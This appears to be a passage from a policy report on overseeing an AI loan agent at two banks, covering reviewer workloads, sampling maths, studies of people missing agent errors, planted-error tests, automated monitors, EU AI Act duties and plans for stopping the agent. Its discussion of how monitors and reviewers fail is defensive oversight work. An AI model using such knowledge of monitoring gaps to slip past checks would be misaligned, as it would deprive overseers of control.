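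A recent case shows that a lack of human review can lead to a large fine under EU law. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed. Because the authority found that the decisions were fully automated, the case does not settle how thorough a review has to be.

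### Three ways to oversee the loan agent

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read an application, check the agent's figures against the bank statements and decide whether to overrule it. A full-time reviewer has about 150 hours a month for this. For the two banks together, the workload would be:

| Arrangement | Cases people see each month | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each case | 20,000 | about 3,300 | about 22 |
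| Review of exceptions, if the agent sends one case in ten to staff | 2,000 | about 330 | just over 2 |
| Monitoring of outcomes through a random sample | 400 | about 67 | less than half of one |

Only the first arrangement could satisfy the ICO's criteria for every applicant. But it removes much of the reason for having an agent, so managers will be tempted to shorten the reviews. Two or three people could approve all 20,000 cases at one minute each, but nobody can check three months of bank statements in that time, so their approvals would provide hardly any oversight.

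People are probably most useful when they review exceptions. In a case study of credit lending, HIIG, a German research institute, calls human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. But a person or system first has to recognise that a case is ambiguous. When the document reader dropped a page of the courier's bank statement, it gave no error message, so the loan agent had no obvious reason to ask for help. One of the flawed assumptions about oversight that the EDPS lists is that systems will hand over unusual cases.

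If 200 of the 20,000 decisions are wrong and the agent sends 120 of those to staff, the other 80 reach customers however good the reviewers are. If the reviewers catch half of the wrong decisions they see, 140 reach customers in total. The bank can reduce that number by having fixed code select many of the cases for review, for example whenever the agent reads a different number of pages than the file contains.

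Monitoring outcomes takes little effort and can reveal patterns that no single file would show, such as a jump in approvals for the self-employed. But it comes too late to protect the people in the sample, and an unaffordable loan is hard to undo once the borrower has spent the money.

### What a sample of 400 can find

The formula for clean test runs also applies to a random sample of real decisions. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of 400 contains no wrong decision is 0.99^400, or about 2%, so the bank would almost certainly find at least one. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance of finding none is about 67%, even though 20 applicants a month would be getting the wrong decision.

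These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half, the chance of reporting no errors rises from 2% to about 13% when the error rate is 1%, and from 67% to about 82% when it is 0.1%. A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence than it appears until the bank knows how often its reviewers miss errors.

If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, only about 40 of the 400 files will be theirs. Even if 5% of decisions about the self-employed are wrong, there is a 13% chance that those 40 files contain no error. The bank could instead take 200 files from the self-employed and 200 from everyone else, which would almost certainly include at least one of those errors. It would then have to weight the two groups when estimating the overall error rate.

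### Do reviewers catch errors?

The largest relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to each choose borrowers or job candidates from 12 pairs of applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). About a third decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had.

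Participants followed the fair and discriminatory AIs equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias, but the discriminatory advice still influenced participants' choices.

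The experiment only loosely resembles bank lending. The "loan" was worth about €4.30 in a game, and participants chose between two people instead of approving or refusing an application. But the participants were professionals who had a financial incentive and were warned about the discriminatory AI, so the bank has little reason to assume that its own reviewers would correct for an agent's bias.

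Supervising an agent may be harder, because an error can occur at any of many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed a check. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect. In earlier interviews, one user described what happens after repeated success: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

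Giving reviewers the agent's trace does not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of a technology company used an agent that browses the web and displays its steps. Participants and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare the cost of aquarium passes. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two of them.

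Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants often defended a wrong answer by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. A loan reviewer could likewise accept a wrong answer because the agent's trace looks reasonable, so the reviewer also needs the original bank statement.

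These studies of agents are small, and their participants were not underwriters. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial tasks and indirect measures. The results give the bank good reason to doubt its reviewers, but the bank can't use them to estimate how often its reviewers miss errors.

### Why a low overrule rate proves little

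Banks can easily count how often reviewers overrule the agent, so this figure is likely to appear in any report on oversight, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers at the UK bank check 1,000 decisions and correctly overrule ten. The overrule rate is 1% whether the agent made ten mistakes and the reviewers caught them all, or it made 40 and they approved the other 30.

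The regulator has been suspicious of such figures for years. Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, summarised the ICO's early view that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Under that view, reviewers can agree with the system routinely, but the bank needs other evidence that they assessed its output.

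Reviewers may also agree because disagreeing is risky for them. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but management prioritised volume, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. A regulator assessing the loan agent's reviewers would benefit from seeing their performance targets.

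A high overrule rate is not a reliable sign of quality either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. The bank should have a second underwriter judge a sample of the overruled cases without knowing which decision came from the agent. The bank should then report how many of the overrules were correct.

### Planted errors

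The bank can measure how many mistakes its reviewers miss by putting invented applications with known mistakes into their queue. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. If reviewers catch 10 of 40 planted mistakes, the second version of the story above is much more likely than the first.

For the loan agent, a test might work as follows:

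1. Underwriters invent 50 applications and give each one a realistic error in the agent's work, such as a missing page or savings counted as income.
2. The bank mixes them into the month's 10,000 real cases, in the same format. Fixed code prevents any payment or letter.
3. Reviewers know that the bank does this, but not which files are invented.
4. The bank records whether each reviewer overruled the agent, and for what reason.

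If reviewers catch 45 of the 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The errors must not cause visible failures, since people already notice those. They must also be rare, because if one file in five contained a planted error, reviewers would check much more carefully than usual and the test would overstate their normal catch rate. The bank should also include some unusual but correct decisions, or a reviewer could score 100% by overruling everything unusual.

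No UK or EU regulator appears to require such a test. While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for it to mandate tests of human oversight, but Article 14 does not explicitly require testing the people who oversee. The view that a regulator would find such evidence persuasive is therefore an inference, but the results show more directly than any other record here whether oversight works. Even bad results would carry some weight if the bank had acted on them.

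### What else reviewers leave behind

Time per case is useful if the bank reports the spread as well as the average. An analyst who approves 200 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day spends about two minutes and 15 seconds on each. Short reviews are a warning sign, but a file may stay open while the reviewer does something else, so long reviews prove little. Dissanayake and colleagues found that activity and confidence were both poor guides to whether people had examined what mattered. A log showing that the reviewer opened the bank statement before approving is somewhat better evidence. Better still, the bank could sometimes hide the agent's income figure until the reviewer has entered one independently. Comparing the two figures would show whether the reviewer can detect a mistake without a hint.

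Training records need the same caution. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. A certificate of attendance does not show whether a reviewer is still prone to this error after training. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The bank could keep the written guidance, each reviewer's results on test files before and after training, and the feedback it gave.

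The bank should also be able to show what happened after a reviewer or customer challenged a decision. Suppose a reviewer spots a missing page on 3 June, engineers add a page count on 6 June, and the bank reopens 40 earlier refusals the following week. This shows that the reviewer had authority and the bank acted on the finding. If reviewers correct the same mistake every week for six months, the bank isn't using what they find.

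### Can software do some of the reviewing?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking outputs cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, so people have to supervise it while it runs. A bank would find that difficult. If each run takes four minutes, as the courier's did, watching all 20,000 runs would take about 1,300 hours a month, and the person watching would have to understand each step as it happened.

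Software can check every step with the same thoroughness. It can also make hidden errors visible, which helps people notice them. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and several AI agents ran laboratory experiments together. Across three experiments, the person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one set of agents introduced. The agents often found problems through code and logs. The person noticed other kinds of problems, such as measurements that kept falling on a 0.05 mm grid when the minimum step was supposed to be 0.01 mm. This supports giving people and agents the checks that each does best.

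Suppose an automated monitor checks all 20,000 of the loan agent's runs, of which 200 end in a wrong decision. It flags 160 of those, along with 396 (2%) of the correct ones. Staff review these 556 cases in about 93 hours. If they recognise 80% of the flagged errors, they correct 128. If staff instead reviewed every case before approving it and caught 40% of the errors, they would correct 80 and spend 3,300 hours. On these invented figures, using the monitor corrects more errors in far less staff time. But if it flagged only 60 of the 200 errors, staff would correct 48, fewer than if they reviewed every case.

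The monitor needs assurance too. If it runs on the same language model as the loan agent, it may misread the same statements. A bank that cannot validate the agent gains little by adding a second system that it cannot validate either. This problem is serious, but it affects some monitors more than others. Validators can fully test code that compares page counts. A language model that judges whether an income figure is plausible needs its own validation, version control and tests with planted errors. The bank can plant thousands of these errors because software can handle the extra work.

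Replacing reviewers with a monitor also creates a legal problem. Software does not count as human involvement under the ICO's test, and Article 14 requires oversight by people. A monitor can help an overseer, but most of the loan agent's decisions would still be solely automated.

People should also check a sample of the cases that the monitor passes, because its alerts don't show which wrong decisions it missed. In the example, the monitor passes about 19,400 cases a month, including 40 wrong decisions. A random sample of 400 would include none of those 40 about 44% of the time. After four monthly samples, the chance of having found no wrong decisions would fall to about 4%, but by then the monitor would have passed 160 of them.

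## What will EU law require of agents that decide on loans or insurance?

The EU AI Act, which the sister bank in the euro area will have to follow, sets its strictest requirements, short of a ban, for high-risk systems. From 2 December 2027 these will include software that assesses whether people can repay a loan. The Act lists the documents that must exist before such a system goes into use.

### Which agents are high-risk

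The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include two that directly concern lenders and insurers: evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies), and assessing risk and setting prices for people in life and health insurance.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decides personal loans | Yes | It evaluates people's creditworthiness |
| Decides loans to limited companies | No | A company is not a natural person, though a sole trader is |
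| Prices life or health insurance | Yes | The list names both |
| Prices car or home insurance | No | The list names neither |
| Decides health insurance claims | Probably not | The wording covers risk assessment and pricing |
| Looks for forged payslips | No | The list exempts systems that detect financial fraud |

Oddly, the list clearly covers a premium that is €3 a month too high, but it may not cover a wrong refusal to pay for an operation, which could hurt someone far more.

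The fraud exception would cover a separate tool that warns staff about forged payslips. It does not cover the whole loan agent, which checks for forgeries but also works out what the applicant can afford. If the bank used the fraud tool's score to reduce the size of loans, the tool would probably lose the exception, because it would be helping to evaluate creditworthiness.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines this as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk system when it decides loans but not when it drafts emails. If a supplier advertises an office agent that can "approve loans in minutes", lending is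 probably one of its intended purposes.

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. An agent that checks whether an applicant has attached three bank statements might be exempt, while one that calculates income from them would not be, because that is profiling. If the bank split the loan agent into several smaller agents, only the clerical ones could be exempt, and their provider would have to document why.

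The European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were still a draft in June 2026. The law firm William Fry expects them to have significant implications for firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness (*High-Risk AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

### When the bank becomes the provider

The Act places most duties on the provider of a system and fewer on the deployer that uses it. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that does this with a loan agent is the agent's provider, even if it bought the underlying language model. The supplier is the provider of the model, but the agent is a separate system with its own prompt, tools and purpose.

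If the sister bank builds the loan agent, or hires a company to build it, and runs it under the bank's name, the bank is both provider and deployer. If the group's technology company in London builds the agent and supplies it under its own name, the technology company is the provider and must appoint a representative in the EU. If the bank buys a finished lending agent from a software firm, the bank is only a deployer, but it also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it.

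A bank can also become a provider by accident. Suppose it licenses an office agent that the supplier intended for emails and spreadsheets, and a lending manager connects it to the credit bureau and tells it to decide loan applications. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the agent's provider because it has changed the agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The supplier must normally help the bank by providing information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Many suppliers will probably specify this, because it is easy to do.

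The Act could also apply to the UK bank. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU, and that might include decisions on loans to people living in France.

### What has moved to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them by 16 months for credit assessment and the other uses in Annex III, as the National Law Review reports. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the legislators' reasons, including the late arrival of technical standards. The amended *Article 113* also postpones the rule that classifies systems as high-risk.

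Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in service before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore launch the loan agent in November 2027 and not have to produce these documents for a while. But the bank expects to adopt a new version of the language model about three times a year. The Act does not settle whether new versions count as significant changes. If each one does, the exemption would last about four months. The rule also gives the bank a reason to keep running an old model just to avoid the duties.

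### What the sister bank must do now

Several parts of the Act already apply:

- **Since February 2025**, the Act has banned certain practices. One is exploiting people's age, disability or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. A loan agent that pushed larger loans on people already in debt might come close to this.
- **Since August 2025**, suppliers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the companies that build on them. The bank should ask for it.
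- **Since August 2026**, people have had to be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* stresses that the Omnibus did not postpone these transparency duties. When the loan agent writes to ask for a missing payslip, it should disclose that it is an AI system.
- **Since 2 December 2026**, providers of systems that were on the market before August have had to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. This may well cover the agent's letters.

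The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The bank may therefore be able to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, in fairness tests when artificial or anonymous data would not reveal a problem. It would have to show why it needed the data, restrict access and delete the data afterwards.

The most immediate requirement comes from the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer credit up to €100,000, including the loan agent's loans. Because it is a directive, the sister bank follows the version in its own country's law.

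Article 18 of the directive gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and have the bank review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions, these rights apply even if an underwriter studied the file carefully, as long as software did part of the assessment.

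The directive also limits what the agent may read about applicants. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information on income, spending and other financial circumstances, and may not use special category data. Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exception for explicit consent, so removing the names of unions and clinics from bank statements becomes much more important.

Social networks are not a permitted source of information either. A scorecard can't search the web, but an agent with a web-search tool might open an applicant's Instagram page even if nobody planned for it to. The bank can block the tool and use the trace to show that the agent never had access to it.

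The lender must also document its assessment procedures and keep the information it relied on. For the courier's application, the useful evidence would be the income figures, the explanation the bank sent, and a note of what the reviewer checked and changed. A second letter confirming the refusal would not show that anyone had reviewed the decision.

### The provider's file

If a sister bank is the loan agent's provider, it needs the documents in this table by December 2027. Some of the duties overlap with banking law, and the Act lets financial institutions meet part of them by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

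| What the Act requires | What it could contain for the loan agent | Can existing governance rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Foreseeable harms, such as refusing people with two employers, with a control and test results for each | Yes, the bank may combine this with its own risk procedures |
| Data governance (Article 10) | The source of the test files, the groups they cover, known gaps and checks for bias | No |
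| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Design, versions, tools, bought-in parts, tests and planned changes | Only with storage: the bank keeps it with its other regulatory records |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Error rates for each task, and results with damaged files and hidden instructions | No |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Who may change the agent, how they test it and who approves it | Mostly, except for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reports |
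| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | How the bank collects live errors, and what it does about them | Yes, the bank may build this into its existing monitoring |

The provider also has to write instructions for use, make logging possible and design the agent so that people can oversee it. The instructions must state the agent's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a bank may choose its own measures, such as separate figures for income errors among salaried and self-employed applicants.

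Article 10 leaves unclear how much the bank must document about the data behind the language model. It requires relevant and sufficiently representative data for training, validation and testing. If a provider develops a system without training a model, the requirements apply only to the test data. The sister bank trains no model, so it could argue that it only has to document its test data. A regulator could answer that the loan agent depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. The bank's reading is more workable, because the bank has never seen the supplier's training data. But it would leave nobody responsible under Article 10 for whether that data suits lending.

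The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after it puts the system into service. It must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning of them. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a fault that made the agent refuse people because of their nationality could qualify. Financial institutions that already report incidents under equivalent EU rules only have to report these breaches of fundamental rights law under the Act.

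### What the deployer adds

Besides overseeing the agent and keeping logs, the sister bank, as deployer, has to follow the provider's instructions, make sure the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the agent, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. It can satisfy the monitoring duty by following its existing governance rules.

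Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of how the system could harm people's rights. Most private companies that use high-risk systems do not need one, but lenders that assess people's creditworthiness and insurers that price life or health cover do. For the loan agent, it would have to cover:

1. the lending process that uses the agent;
2. how long and how often the bank will use it, for example for about 10,000 applications a month;
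3. the groups it is likely to affect, such as self-employed people and recent immigrants with foreign documents;
4. the specific harms they could suffer;
5. how people will oversee the agent;
6. what the bank will do if a harm occurs, including how applicants can complain.

The bank can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, but that assessment focuses on the use of personal data, and some harms arise in other ways. For example, if the agent accepts documents only through a phone app, a blind applicant may be unable to apply, even if the bank protects personal data carefully.

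The bank also has to send the results to the authority that checks compliance. That authority could then learn of a risk before any customer complains, and could later compare the bank's predictions with what happened.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, unless other EU law already provides that right. Loan applicants can already seek explanations under the Consumer Credit Directive and the GDPR, so Article 86 may matter more to people buying insurance.

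### The bank assesses itself

Before the agent goes into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the agent meets the high-risk requirements. Providers of credit and insurance systems do this themselves, without the outside body that assesses some medical devices and machines. The sister bank would check its quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that it had designed the agent and planned the monitoring as documented. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the agent in an EU database.

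The CE marking would therefore show that the bank had declared its own agent compliant, not that any regulator agreed. The declaration is still useful evidence, because the bank takes responsibility for it and an authority can check the supporting documentation. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A provider can show compliance more easily by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they prove otherwise. Without a standard, the provider has to justify its own method for each requirement.

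The standards are late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until that October. That draft is among the least useful to a bank, which can meet most of its quality management duty by following its governance rules. Standards on accuracy, data and risk management would help a bank more, because following existing rules in those areas counts for little or nothing under the Act. Even a good general standard is unlikely to settle how many self-employed applicants a loan agent's test set should include.

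### Who checks, and what they have published on agents

The national financial supervisor normally checks a lender's compliance with the AI Act, although a member state may choose another body. The authority can demand the documentation and the data used for testing and, in limited circumstances, the source code. If it finds something relevant to the soundness of a bank in the euro area's joint supervision system, it must tell the European Central Bank, which does not itself enforce the Act.

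The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions. Hogan Lovells cautions that a bank that satisfies its prudential supervisor does not automatically comply with the Act. The EBA noted that banks cannot count compliance with existing financial rules on human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity towards compliance with the Act, even where those rules are extensive. A bank may therefore have to describe the same control twice. The EBA already expects banks that automate credit decisions to understand their models, guard against bias and keep results traceable, under lending guidelines that predate the Act.

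The ECB's public statements set a demanding standard for AI in general. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), one of the ECB's representatives on its Supervisory Board, said that "AI does not dilute responsibility" and criticised banks that split responsibility for AI between technology teams, business lines and control functions without clear accountability. Machado does not consider a bank to be truly in control of a model if it cannot explain, in terms that are meaningful for decisions, why the model behaves as it does.

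A strict reading of that test would rule out the loan agent, because nobody can fully explain how its language model reads a bank statement. A milder reading would require the bank to explain which figures determined a decision and what causes errors in them, which it could do if fixed code makes the final calculation. The milder reading is more plausible because more than 85% of the large banks Machado described already used AI. However, no supervisor appears to have confirmed this reading for agents, and Machado mentions them only in passing.

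The ECB is not trying to discourage AI. Montagner (2026), in *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, another speech from the Supervisory Board, suggested that the greatest risk to European banks may be the innovations they fail to pursue. In November, the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers, reported that virtually all the banks it supervises use AI, for purposes that include credit assessment. The ECB had asked each of these banks to submit, by the end of October, a plan to address the risks of the most advanced models. It was mainly concerned that attackers could use such models to find weaknesses in banks' systems. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities had issued a joint statement on the same risk in July (ESMA, 2026).

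The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in February. It covers pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and also touches on AI (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, ESMA interprets algorithmic trading broadly, so an investment firm whose agent places orders should check whether the algorithmic trading rules apply before looking for rules about agents. A member of ESMA's stakeholder group mentioned agents in a presentation on asset management at the group's July meeting (ESMA, *Summary of conclusions*, 2026), but this was not ESMA's position.

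In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on AI governance in insurance. It covers fairness, data governance, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and cybersecurity. The opinion adds no new requirements and excludes systems that are prohibited or high-risk under the AI Act (EIOPA, 2025). An agent that prices life insurance is therefore subject to the Act's high-risk duties, while one that prices car insurance is subject to insurance law as EIOPA interprets it in the opinion. An insurer with both agents could use much of the same evidence, but only the life insurance agent would need a declaration of conformity.

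None of these EU authorities appears to have published an equivalent of the FCA's November page on agents.

### Does the Act suit agents?

The Act regulates AI according to its risks (Almada, 2024, *The EU AI Act*), and much of its method comes from product safety law. Under that law, a manufacturer decides what a product is for, checks that it is safe for that purpose, and puts it on the market. This works best if the purpose is clear and the product changes little.

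The Act's definition of an AI system includes "varying levels of autonomy" and decisions that influence virtual environments, so it clearly covers agents. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, which is relevant if a customer's agent sends the loan agent misleading messages. The Act classifies systems by use, and the loan agent's purpose is clear, so a lender cannot leave the high-risk category by replacing a scorecard with an agent. In the US, the same replacement would take the lending decision out of the scope of the main guidance on models.

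Under the Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. The loan agent changes about 39 times a year, so the bank would want to plan for as many of those changes as possible in that assessment.

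A bank could include a change plan in its technical documentation. The plan might allow a new version of the language model if the rate of wrong income figures for self-employed applicants stays below 2%. Suppose the bank tests the new version on 300 of these applicants' files and finds three errors. The measured rate is 1%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 2.6%, so the bank has not yet shown that the true rate is below 2%. It would need to test about 390 files and still find only three errors to show this.

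The better reading of the Act is probably that a planned change is acceptable if the bank has tested it against fixed limits and can quickly reverse it. The bank can foresee that a new version will arrive but not how it will behave, and the tests in its plan catch only the faults that somebody thought of. That objection is sound, but applying it strictly would require a full assessment three times a year for model updates alone. The Act allows changes planned in advance for systems that keep learning after release, but it is less clear how far that helps a bank whose supplier replaces the whole model.

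The Act works least well for agents with no fixed purpose. An employee might ask an ordinary office agent to "sort these applicants by who looks safest", and the bank might not discover for months that it had been using a high-risk system without a conformity assessment, a rights assessment or a named overseer. The Act would make the bank the provider and hold it liable for how its staff used the agent, which defenders of the Act would say is the intended result. But the applicants' creditworthiness would still have been judged by a system that nobody had tested for that task.

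The bank can prevent most of this by denying office agents access to credit files and loan applications. It can then show a supervisor the list of permissions and a test in which an office agent tried to open an application and failed. A policy telling staff not to use office agents for lending would be much weaker evidence, because the employee in the example may not think of sorting a list as lending.

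## How does a firm show it can stop an agent and carry on without it?

The AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt the sister bank's loan agent. Both banks also need a plan for handling loans after their agent is stopped, because about 330 people a day will keep applying to each bank and some loans will be partway to being paid out. The relevant rules mostly concern computer system failures, but according to Addleshaw Goddard, UK regulators consider that their rules already apply to AI.

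### What the banks have to write down

UK banks, insurers, payment firms and some large investment firms must identify their important business services, which are those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the firm or the financial system. For each one, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the longest disruption it judges bearable. It then tests whether it would stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

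The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It covers all of a financial firm's information and communication technology (ICT), with stricter duties for "critical or important functions". A language model that the sister bank uses over the internet is almost certainly an ICT service.

| Rule | Document | Loan agent entry |
|---|---|---|
| UK: important services and impact tolerances | A list that the board approves | Personal lending, with a tolerance of three days |
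| UK: mapping | A map of the people, systems and suppliers behind each service | The model supplier, the cloud company that hosts the model, the credit bureau |
| UK: scenario tests | Test plans, results and lessons | A two-day loss of the model |
| UK: self-assessment | A written account of compliance, which the board approves and the regulator can request | Known weaknesses, such as too few trained underwriters |
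| DORA: risk framework | Policies, with a review at least once a year | What could fail in the agent, and which controls would catch it |
| DORA: register of suppliers | An up-to-date record of all ICT contracts | The supplier and its important subcontractors |
| DORA: contract terms | A written contract | Service levels, help during incidents, rights to audit and terminate |
| DORA: testing | A test programme and reports, at least yearly for systems behind critical or important functions | Recovery drills, and attacks through uploaded files |
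| DORA: exit plans | A tested plan for leaving a supplier | How to move to another model or back to the scorecard |
| DORA: incident reports | A log of incidents and reports of major ones | Times, applicants affected, cause and repair |

The UK bank could reasonably leave new personal loans off its list, because waiting two extra days for £3,000 is an inconvenience to most people, and the FCA distinguishes inconvenience from intolerable harm. The bank would then need no impact tolerance for the loan agent, though the outsourcing rules might still require an exit plan. The examples below assume the bank has listed personal lending.

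A limit measured in days doesn't help when an agent runs without interruption but lends to the wrong people. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), the Bank of England's *Effective practices* (2025), a joint paper with the FCA and the PRA on recovering from cyberattacks, reports that the most mature firms had considered measuring disruption by value and volume as well as duration. The UK bank could add a second tolerance based on volume, such as 50 unaffordable loans.

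### The model supplier goes offline for two days

A supplier's outage could leave a firm without its agent for about two days. The FCA pointed to the 2025 disruptions at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare when it reviewed the first year of its full resilience regime, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA reflects on operational resilience regime one year on*. Somebody might also switch a model off deliberately, and McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for that.

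A complete failure is easy to detect because every call to the model returns an error. A partial failure is harder to detect, since the agent may keep retrying and leave more and more cases half done. The bank could have ordinary code stop the agent whenever a tenth of its calls in a ten-minute period fail.

The UK bank receives 330 applications a day and each takes four minutes, so about one is in progress at any moment. But if the agent asks 1,000 applicants a month for another document and they take three days to reply, about 100 more applications are waiting for a reply. Staff need a list of those applicants and what the agent asked them for, or the replies will go unread.

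The most dangerous half-finished case is a loan where the agent has ordered the payment but not received confirmation. When the agent restarts, it may order the payment again. The bank can prevent a double payment by giving each loan a single payment reference and having the payment system reject any second use of it.

The bank then has to decide 330 applications a day some other way. If an underwriter needs 30 minutes to assess an application from scratch, the work takes 165 hours a day and requires 22 people. A bank that has automated its lending will not have 22 spare underwriters. If it brings back the old scorecard, which can settle 70% of cases, it needs about seven underwriters to assess the remaining 99 applications a day.

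The scorecard could fail along with the agent. It needs about 15 facts on each applicant, and the language model may now be extracting those facts from uploaded documents. If so, the bank would have to keep a form that applicants can fill in themselves. It also can't loosen its lending checks during an outage, because the rule requiring a reasonable assessment of creditworthiness still applies.

When the supplier's service resumes, the bank should check which version of the model it is getting, as it would after any supplier update. It should also fetch new credit files for applicants who have been waiting. It can then rerun its 500 stored applications and, if the results look normal, let the agent work through the backlog.

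The bank could rehearse all this by blocking the agent's connection to the supplier for a working day and handling real applications without it. The rehearsal would leave a record of when decisions resumed, how many the scorecard and the staff each made, and the age of the oldest case. A record showing that seven underwriters decided 62 applications in the day, 37 fewer than the bank needed, is much stronger evidence than a plan that only names them. At that rate, 74 applicants would still be waiting when the supplier's service returned. The board could then train more underwriters or accept the delay, and the self-assessment should record which it chose.

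An exit plan has to cover a permanent outage, for example if the supplier goes out of business. The bank could run its 500 stored applications through a second supplier's model every few months. That model would need a different prompt and separate validation, which costs money. The bank should also check where the second supplier runs its model, because both suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company.

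### Who supervises the supplier

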